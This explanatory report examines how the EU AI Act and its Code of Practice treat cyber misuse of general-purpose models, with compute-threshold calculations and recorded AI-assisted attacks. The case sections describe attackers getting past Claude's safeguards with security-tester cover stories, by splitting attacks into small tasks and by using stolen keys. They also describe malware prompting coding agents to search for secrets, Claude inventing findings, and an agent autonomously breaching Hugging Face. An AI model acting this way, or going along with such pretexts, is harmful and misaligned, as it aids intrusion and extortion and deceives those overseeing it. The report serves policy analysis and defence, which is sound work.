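# How regulation of general-purpose AI models treats misuse for cyberattacks

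## General-purpose models, cyber misuse and the laws that apply

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini hold conversations, translate, summarise documents and write computer code. Their coding ability helps both attackers and defenders, because finding a flaw in a program is much the same work whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it. Criminals and states have both used such models in attacks. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the companies that build these models, including some that concern how other people use them.

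The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model alongside the text of that article. The model must competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers must be able to integrate it into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the company sells the model, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

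The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains in its answers to companies' questions that a model becomes an "AI system" once someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions such as running programs or calling on other services, and the Commission applies the rules for both systems and models to them.

### Weights, services and downloads

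A trained model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which accounts for much of the difficulty in regulating misuse.

Most companies with leading models keep the weights on servers they control. Customers send requests through a chat page or an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and receive only the answers. The company can screen each request, refuse it, keep a record of it, and close the account of a customer who seems to be preparing an attack. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot see what users are doing with it or recall their copies, and users can retrain their copies until they no longer refuse anything.

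The Act treats both routes as "placing on the market". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for these models counts a first release in the EU by API, download, cloud service or integration into an application. It also counts some internal use, such as when a company runs the model in a process essential to a service it sells. A company that publishes a model's weights is therefore still subject to the rules, but it loses most of the tools it would otherwise have for complying after release.

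The provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. A downstream developer builds a product, such as a coding assistant or a customer-service bot, on someone else's model. The user works with the model or a product built on it. An attacker is usually a user, perhaps a paying customer under a false name or someone with a downloaded copy of the model.

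According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a downstream developer who retrains a model becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and even then is responsible only for the change. The Commission counts a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and republishes it would not normally become a provider under this threshold, even though this is the change an attacker wants. The threshold does not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

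### What counts as cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is the use of a model by a person, a group or a state to carry out intrusions, blackmail or supply-chain attacks.

An intrusion is entry into a computer system without permission. The attacker looks for a weakness, either writes code to exploit it or steals a password, and then moves through the network towards what they want to take. A model can help at any of these steps, and an agent can carry out several in sequence.

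Extortion often follows. The attacker demands money and threatens to publish stolen data, keep the victim locked out of it or do other damage. A model can search thousands of stolen files for embarrassing ones and write the demand in the victim's language.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software, a service or a component that many organisations rely on. Victims then unknowingly give the attacker access, typically by installing what looks like a routine update. One operation can involve all three types of attack, as when an attacker uses a tampered component to break into an organisation's systems, steals data and demands a ransom.

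A model can also break into a system without being told to. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported it as the first known case of its kind and cited experts who saw in it both the danger of losing control over advanced systems and the danger of models being used for cyberattacks.

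Misuse by a person and a break-in that a model carries out on its own call for different remedies. To counter misuse, a provider can look for malicious intent in requests, check who the customer is and close the account. An autonomous break-in has no malicious customer to find, but training the model to stay within its task and containing it tightly while it works can help. Tests of hacking ability are useful for both, since a model that cannot break into anything poses neither danger. EU guidance for providers lists loss of control and "cyber offence" as separate risks, with misuse covered under "cyber offence".

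### Three layers of law

Duties on the model's provider, such as those in the AI Act, aim to make a model less useful to attackers and harder to steal. Criminal law applies to the attacker, who commits an offence by breaking into a system or extorting money, whatever tool they use. Security law puts duties on the organisations that attackers target and on the makers of the products those organisations rely on. In the EU, it includes the NIS2 Directive, which covers operators in sectors such as energy and health, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, describes the Cyber Resilience Act as complementary to the AI Act.

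The first layer is the newest. It appeals to regulators because the provider is a known company that they can find and fine, whereas the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or working for a government. But a provider can comply fully and still have customers who get around its safeguards, and the other two layers have to deal with those customers.

### What the AI Act asks of providers

The Act has one set of duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and a second set for providers of the most advanced ones.

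The first set of duties, in Article 53, requires a provider to keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The provider must also tell downstream developers what the model can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the weights and the model poses no systemic risk.

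Almost nothing in this list concerns attacks. The closest item is the acceptable-use policy, which providers must include in the information they give downstream developers. Such a policy may well forbid hacking, but Article 53 only requires providers to document it, not to enforce it. The AI Act therefore allows a model that falls under Article 53 alone to reach the market without any test of what an attacker could do with it.

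Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. In the Act this means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Open-source models get no exemption at this level. The provider must:

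- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm, and document the results;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities;
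- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

The last of these duties is the only one of the four that mentions cybersecurity, and it covers attacks on the model. It bears on misuse indirectly, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model with no provider watching, just like someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Attacks carried out with the model fall under the second duty, which covers risks from the model's "use", including use by customers and strangers. That duty applies only if the attacks amount to a systemic risk, and Article 55 does not say which attacks do.

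The duty to report incidents covers cases where mitigation fails. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for the provider to report a serious incident that the model's development or use causes despite efforts to prevent it.

All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. During the first year the Commission could talk to providers, but it gained the power to formally investigate and fine them only on 2 August 2026. When it announced the change, the Commission named cybersecurity among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, along with harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In 2026 the EU also agreed to postpone rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems in sensitive fields or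 inside regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

Providers have longer to comply for older models: the deadline is 2 August 2027 for any model placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This is rather late for an open-weight model from 2024, because people will have been copying it for three years by then.

### The Code of Practice

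Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate risks, but it does not say how thoroughly, and it does not mention cyberattacks by name. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, over three rounds of consultation that drew more than 1,600 written submissions by the European Commission's count. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that a provider following the safety and security chapter must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

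The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary and adequate for showing compliance with the AI Act, and offers companies that sign it less paperwork and more legal certainty. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warned clients that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take a company that follows it to comply with the Act.

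CSET was wrong on this point. Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request), but only providers that meet such a standard get a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the amending law of July 2026 confirms this, stating that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant that presumption. The same law removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, an approval that CSET had still expected. A signatory that follows the Code therefore has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission can still disagree.

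Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first to sign. The Commission's list is shorter, with 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one for cyber misuse. That chapter is unlikely to apply to many of the 21, because they are small firms. The share of the most advanced providers that have signed is a better measure, and according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant ones have.

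Meta is the best-known company that has not signed the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the refusal in July 2025, saying "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*), and the company had still not signed a year later. None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, has signed either. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published the weights of major models, so some of the companies outside the Code also have less control over their users. Mistral AI publishes weights too, but it did sign.

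A company can legally decline to sign the Code, but the duties of Article 55 still apply. A non-signatory must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It has to describe what it does about each duty and argue that this is enough, without relying on a text the Commission has already accepted. It may also attract more scrutiny, as ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* noted at the time.

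It is less clear how far such a company may depart from the Code. The AI Office put its first formal questions to providers on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the questions show the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a company that refuses to sign will still be judged by the Code, and will have to explain what it does about cyber offence in much the same detail as those that signed.

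## Recorded cases of AI-assisted intrusion, blackmail and supply-chain attack

Much of the detail in published cases of AI-assisted attacks comes from model providers, because victims see the break-in but not the attacker's exchanges with the model. Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, has described several operations at length, but it chooses which cases to publish and sees only what attackers do with its own models.

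### Blackmail of at least 17 organisations

In June 2025, Anthropic identified a criminal who was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and blackmail the data's owners. Within about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The attacker gave the agent a file of standing instructions, which included a cover story that the user was a security tester working under contract. Companies do hire people to find and report weaknesses in their systems by breaking into them, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to these testers. The file also set out the attacker's preferred methods, but the agent made many of the decisions itself. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points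 for weaknesses, helped break into networks and collect passwords, and disguised malicious programs as ordinary software.

Claude then went through the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. The attacker threatened to publish the victims' files instead of using the common tactic of locking victims out of them. Claude wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually within two or three days, and mentioned the regulators most likely to punish the victim for a leak. It also drew up fallback plans, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

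Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners and began building a classifier, a program to flag requests related to this type of attack. The company did not report whether any victims paid. The instructions and ransom notes in its report are simulated examples, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's description against the attacker's own files.

### Espionage through a commercial model

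In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a more automated operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group's operators kept Claude cooperating by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be carrying out defensive tests. They also built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave these to separate copies of the agent. A request to list the services on a network, or to check whether a password works, looks routine to anyone who cannot see the rest of the attack.

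Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack or deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The activity went on long enough to trigger detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities, and later expanded its detection systems.

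Outside researchers doubted that the campaign had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Dan Goodin's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) quoted Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from a model than everyone else does. Others compared the campaign to the automated hacking tools that attackers have used for decades.

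Some of these doubts are reasonable. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which are good evidence of automation but a poor measure of what the work achieved. The group relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and few of its break-ins are confirmed. Anthropic also did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state or publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other investigators look for the same group.

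Anthropic had partly conceded the point about autonomy in the report itself, acknowledging that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic published network addresses and domains for several cases in its 2026 report, but these do not help establish who was behind the 2025 campaign. The 2025 case is good evidence that a capable group ran much of a real espionage operation through a commercial model, but the 80 to 90% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

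### The compromise of Nx

The attackers who tampered with Nx, a set of tools for building software, in August 2025 did not need an account with any AI company. Nx had about 4.6 million weekly downloads from npm, a public library of software packages, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025).

The unidentified attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflow to steal a publishing token, a kind of password for releasing new versions. On 26 August they used it to release versions containing malware, which stayed available for just over five hours, according to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025).

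The malware searched each machine for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then published what it found under the victim's own account on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. If the programmer had installed an AI coding agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, the malware prompted the agent to help with the search. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this to an older practice called "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on the victim's machine.

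*The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a post on a personal blog, reports that the attack affected 2,180 GitHub accounts and exposed 7,200 code repositories. BeyondMachines reported that the security firm Wiz counted more than 1,000 GitHub tokens that still worked and about 20,000 leaked files. It is unclear how much the AI agents added to these losses, because the malware could also search for files without them. The agents were not used to steal the token or publish the tampered versions.

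The AI companies had little evidence of misuse, because each request came from a real customer's machine and programmers often ask coding agents to look through their files. Socket, the security firm where Gooding and colleagues work, said its own scanner had detected the malware by examining the package.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them show how widely AI-assisted attacks have spread.

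| Who acted | Targets and victims | Work done by the model | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware when security products detected it | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Many companies, including a software provider through which they took data from about 200 of its customers | Nearly all the work in the theft through that provider | Set general goals and made the ransom demands |
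| A Chinese-speaking group | About 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries | Searched security products for unknown flaws and scouted foreign government networks | Built the system and directed some of the break-ins |
| A lone French-speaking activist | 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, at least 14 of which the activist got into | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped to write attack tools | Chose the targets and published the stolen data |

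Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or access, often through fake emails or websites.

The French-speaking activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer to the provider. A program switched between keys so that the activist's requests mixed with those of the rightful owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates also took keys from their victims, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic said that all these keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody had broken into its own systems.

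A trade in stolen access has grown alongside the attacks. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and installed a program that stole their Anthropic login details. It then sold those details to other resellers.

Anthropic's account of the Russian-speaking group fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Microsoft had also described one of the group's methods, an attack through hotel Wi-Fi, in July 2026. The Chinese-speaking group is harder to attribute. Anthropic calls its work espionage, but two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive security. Anthropic also writes that all of the group's hands-on break-ins targeted victims in China, which seems inconsistent with its statement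 that the group took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it, and CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* focused on this finding. But Anthropic also reported that the attackers used familiar methods, that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. Anthropic said it had picked its most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to the average attacker.

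A broader sample comes from the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to make malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic detected through automated checks and its own investigations.

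### The attack on the European Commission

An AI-assisted cyberattack hit the European Commission itself in October 2026. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), but did not acknowledge it publicly until 19 November, after press reports. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) noted that this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack that used an AI tool.

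The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff as a whole and knew of no ransom demand. He declined to name the attacker or the tool.

Politico reported that the EU's own cybersecurity service had identified the tool as ARTEX, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). ARTEX is a free program, released in July 2026, that connects to commercial AI models and uses them to find and exploit weaknesses. Its stated purpose is security testing. Regnier's silence means outsiders cannot tell which model the attackers used or whether its provider noticed anything.

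The FBI had warned a week earlier that both criminals and states were using ARTEX, and that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. GitHub had removed the program on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reported that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet by late November, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

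### Official warnings and figures

On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. Software companies were already fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

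The assessment had changed three weeks later, when the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacking largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with model access from illegal resellers.

The NCSC said that the weaknesses involved in the attacks were all familiar and that the frameworks gave attackers no tools they could not already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. The agency concluded that standard good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

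That is reassuring only for organisations that follow the practice. An automated search can now find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

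Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the daily rate in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total also includes those that did not. A single break-in at a shared supplier could produce many reports, so there may have been fewer attacks than reports.

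On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It called ARTEX one example of a wider shift towards automated attacks. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving such tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

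The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) pointed out. The British, Japanese and American warnings together make a real increase likely, but none includes a count of attacks in which investigators have confirmed the use of AI.

### Where duties on providers could have helped

In both the blackmail and the espionage cases, the attackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers. Mandatory safeguard testing before release could have shown how easily this pretence worked. Providers could also require proof of identity and permission before their models help anyone break into a system. A state or an organised gang could forge the documents or set up a front company, but that is much harder than typing a false claim into an instruction file.

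A provider that checks each request separately will miss an attack divided into harmless-looking tasks. Monitoring an account over several days works better, and sustained activity exposed the espionage campaign. But the extortionist had about a month to operate, and the fastest breaches in Anthropic's 2026 cases took two to three hours. Monitoring can shorten a campaign and spare later victims, but it will often be too slow to help the first victim.

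All the cyber misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra protections against such use. Those protections may have deterred some attackers, but attackers may also have got what they needed from the other models, or some misuse of Fable and Mythos may have gone undetected. Whatever the reason, a rule that applied only to a company's most capable model would not have covered any of these cases.

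Stolen keys weaken identity checks, because the attacker is using the key of a customer the provider has already approved. The provider can look for sudden changes in how a customer uses the model and cancel the key, but it cannot stop customers from leaving keys in public code. In the Nx case, an AI company could have trained its agent to ask the user before searching for passwords. That might have reduced the losses, but it would not have stopped programmers from installing the malware.

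The makers of a tool such as ARTEX are not model providers if they only supply a program that calls other companies' models. When the tool calls a commercial model, the model's provider can see and refuse the requests. An attacker who connects the tool to a downloaded open-weight model avoids that check.

Providers also cannot control the exposed keys, reused passwords and unpatched software that most of these attackers used to get in. The organisations that run the systems are responsible for those weaknesses, which fall under security law such as the NIS2 Directive.

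## Which models the EU rules cover

The duty to assess and reduce the risk of cyber misuse applies only to models with systemic risk. Whether the duty covers a model therefore depends on how the EU defines that category, and on how it treats retrained copies, models with published weights and models that only a few companies can use.

### The test for systemic risk

To be covered, a model must first be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate text (including computer code), speech, or images or video from text. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess, falls outside the rules however much computing power its developer used.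 A model that could only find flaws in software might also fall outside them, although every model identified in the recorded cases was a general one.

A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the figure for a general-purpose model. The Commission can change this threshold, or add measures such as scores on standard tests, by adopting a delegated act, which is a type of secondary law.

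A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before the main training run starts. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model long before anyone can test its hacking ability.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores, and the extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. The provider generally cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. This is sensible for cyber misuse, given how easily attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers.

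The comparison with the most advanced models is less well suited to cyber misuse. The European Commission compares models at the time of notification, and the best models keep improving. In 2027 a company could train a model as capable as the one that helped a criminal blackmail 17 organisations in 2025, and argue that it was now far behind the most advanced models. The model could still be just as useful to a blackmailer whose victims had not improved their defences.

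The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive. These criteria are useful for assessing the risk of cyberattacks because attackers in several recorded cases ran models as agents that scanned networks and tried passwords.

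Until the Commission designates such a model, its provider does not have to notify anyone or carry out the duties in Article 55. The duties start when the Commission tells the provider of its decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. As of May 2026, the Commission had not used this power, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026).

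### Calculating training compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate number of operations used in training, or training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

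| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The smaller model is at 63% of the threshold and would cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The European Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, which could matter for a model just under the threshold but not for this one.

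The formula works for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering the total number would overstate the compute. A provider can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. One of the Commission's examples uses chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in a little over 23 days.

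The total includes later training and the computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer threw away. It leaves out safety testing and failed experiments.

### Retrained models

The one-third threshold for becoming the provider of a retrained model is hard to reach. If a firm retrained the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of hacking exercises, it would use 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the original 3.6 × 10²⁵. The firm would need 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original, which is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

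If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the European Commission uses a third of 10²⁵ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That threshold is lower for this model, but still more than a hundred times what the firm used.

The one-third rule appears to remain in place, because the European Commission's notice on enforcement from 2 August 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, still refers providers to the guidelines. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the criterion and described it as "primarily forward-looking".

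The one-third compute threshold is only indicative. The European Commission could argue that a company that removed a model's safeguards had significantly changed its systemic risk, and so had become a provider despite using little compute. But the Commission has told companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third, so the company would have a good defence. An attacker who retrains a model for private use does not place it on the market.

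When a provider retrains its own model, the European Commission counts every version from the same main training run as one model, even if the provider sells a version under a new name. The provider's duties therefore carry over from one version to the next.

Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the rules. The Commission accepts that this extra time may also cover a new release built on an older model. A provider could therefore train an old model further to make it much better at hacking, and might still not have to comply until then.

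### Why compute is an imperfect sign of hacking ability

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. It chose the measure because compute combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily. They can also estimate it in advance, whereas a hacking test needs a working model. But a model can become much better at hacking with little or no change in its training compute.

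Some of the improvement comes after the main training run. Developers often give a model thousands of programming problems and reward the solutions that work. This can also make the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It counts towards the total training compute, but may add too little to take a model over the threshold.

An attacker can also let the model reason for longer or try again, which uses more computing power but does not count as training. If one attempt at a break-in has a 2% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

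What a model can do also depends on its tools. A model that can scan a network, run code and read the results can carry out an attack that the same model could only describe in a chat window. Programs such as ARTEX add these abilities without changing the model's training compute.

Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated 1 trillion of those tokens and the developer has kept them private, the developer must also count the operations used to generate them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 0.8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁴.

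That is about a quarter of the threshold. The Commission does not count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the larger model, even though the small model may have learned much of the larger one's hacking skill.

Direct tests measure that skill better. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to compare models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and was the only model ever to finish all 32. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

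The Commission could add a test like this to the criteria through a delegated act. It would have to replace the test regularly, because a test can't distinguish between leading models once they all pass it. A sensible arrangement would keep the compute threshold for early warning and use hacking tests to catch smaller models. For now, a small model that is good at hacking comes under Article 55 only if the Commission notices and designates it.

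### Open-weight models

A provider that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk has the same duties as one that keeps them private. The provider is the company that uploads the model, not the website that hosts it. An open-source model's licence can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or security, but criminals have little reason to obey it.

The duties are much harder to carry out once the weights are public. The European Commission expects a provider to keep assessing and reducing systemic risk for as long as the model is in use. A company that has published the weights can release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. No provider sees their requests, so there may also be nobody who can tell that an attack involved the model.

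Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee in May 2026 that the Commission could restrict a model's availability on the European market in extreme cases, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A restriction could remove official downloads in the EU, but not the copies that people already have. Designating a model after its weights are public also comes too late to affect those copies.

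Most of the protection therefore has to come from decisions the provider makes before release. The provider should test the model with its refusals trained away, as an attacker would use it, because testing only the original version would understate the risk.

A provider can also explicitly prohibit anyone from distributing or using its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the European Commission regards that company as the provider. This makes the company responsible for the product, but it does nothing about an attacker who downloads the weights outside the EU and uses them against European victims.

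Open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so at that pace an open-weight model would match it around October or November. It could well take longer, because Mythos was unusually far ahead of other models. In May, Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the European Parliament, questioned whether EU rules could deal with open-source equivalents appearing within six to twelve months, including from China.

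CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, described the delay as a window in which defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone has access to a model that can find the same ones. But it added that early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and that the window helps only if smaller defenders get access too.

Open release is one way to give defenders access to a model. A hospital or ministry can download the model, run it on its own machines, and use it to check its software for flaws without sending the code to a foreign company. It can also adapt the model to old or unusual systems. Independent researchers can study how the model fails.

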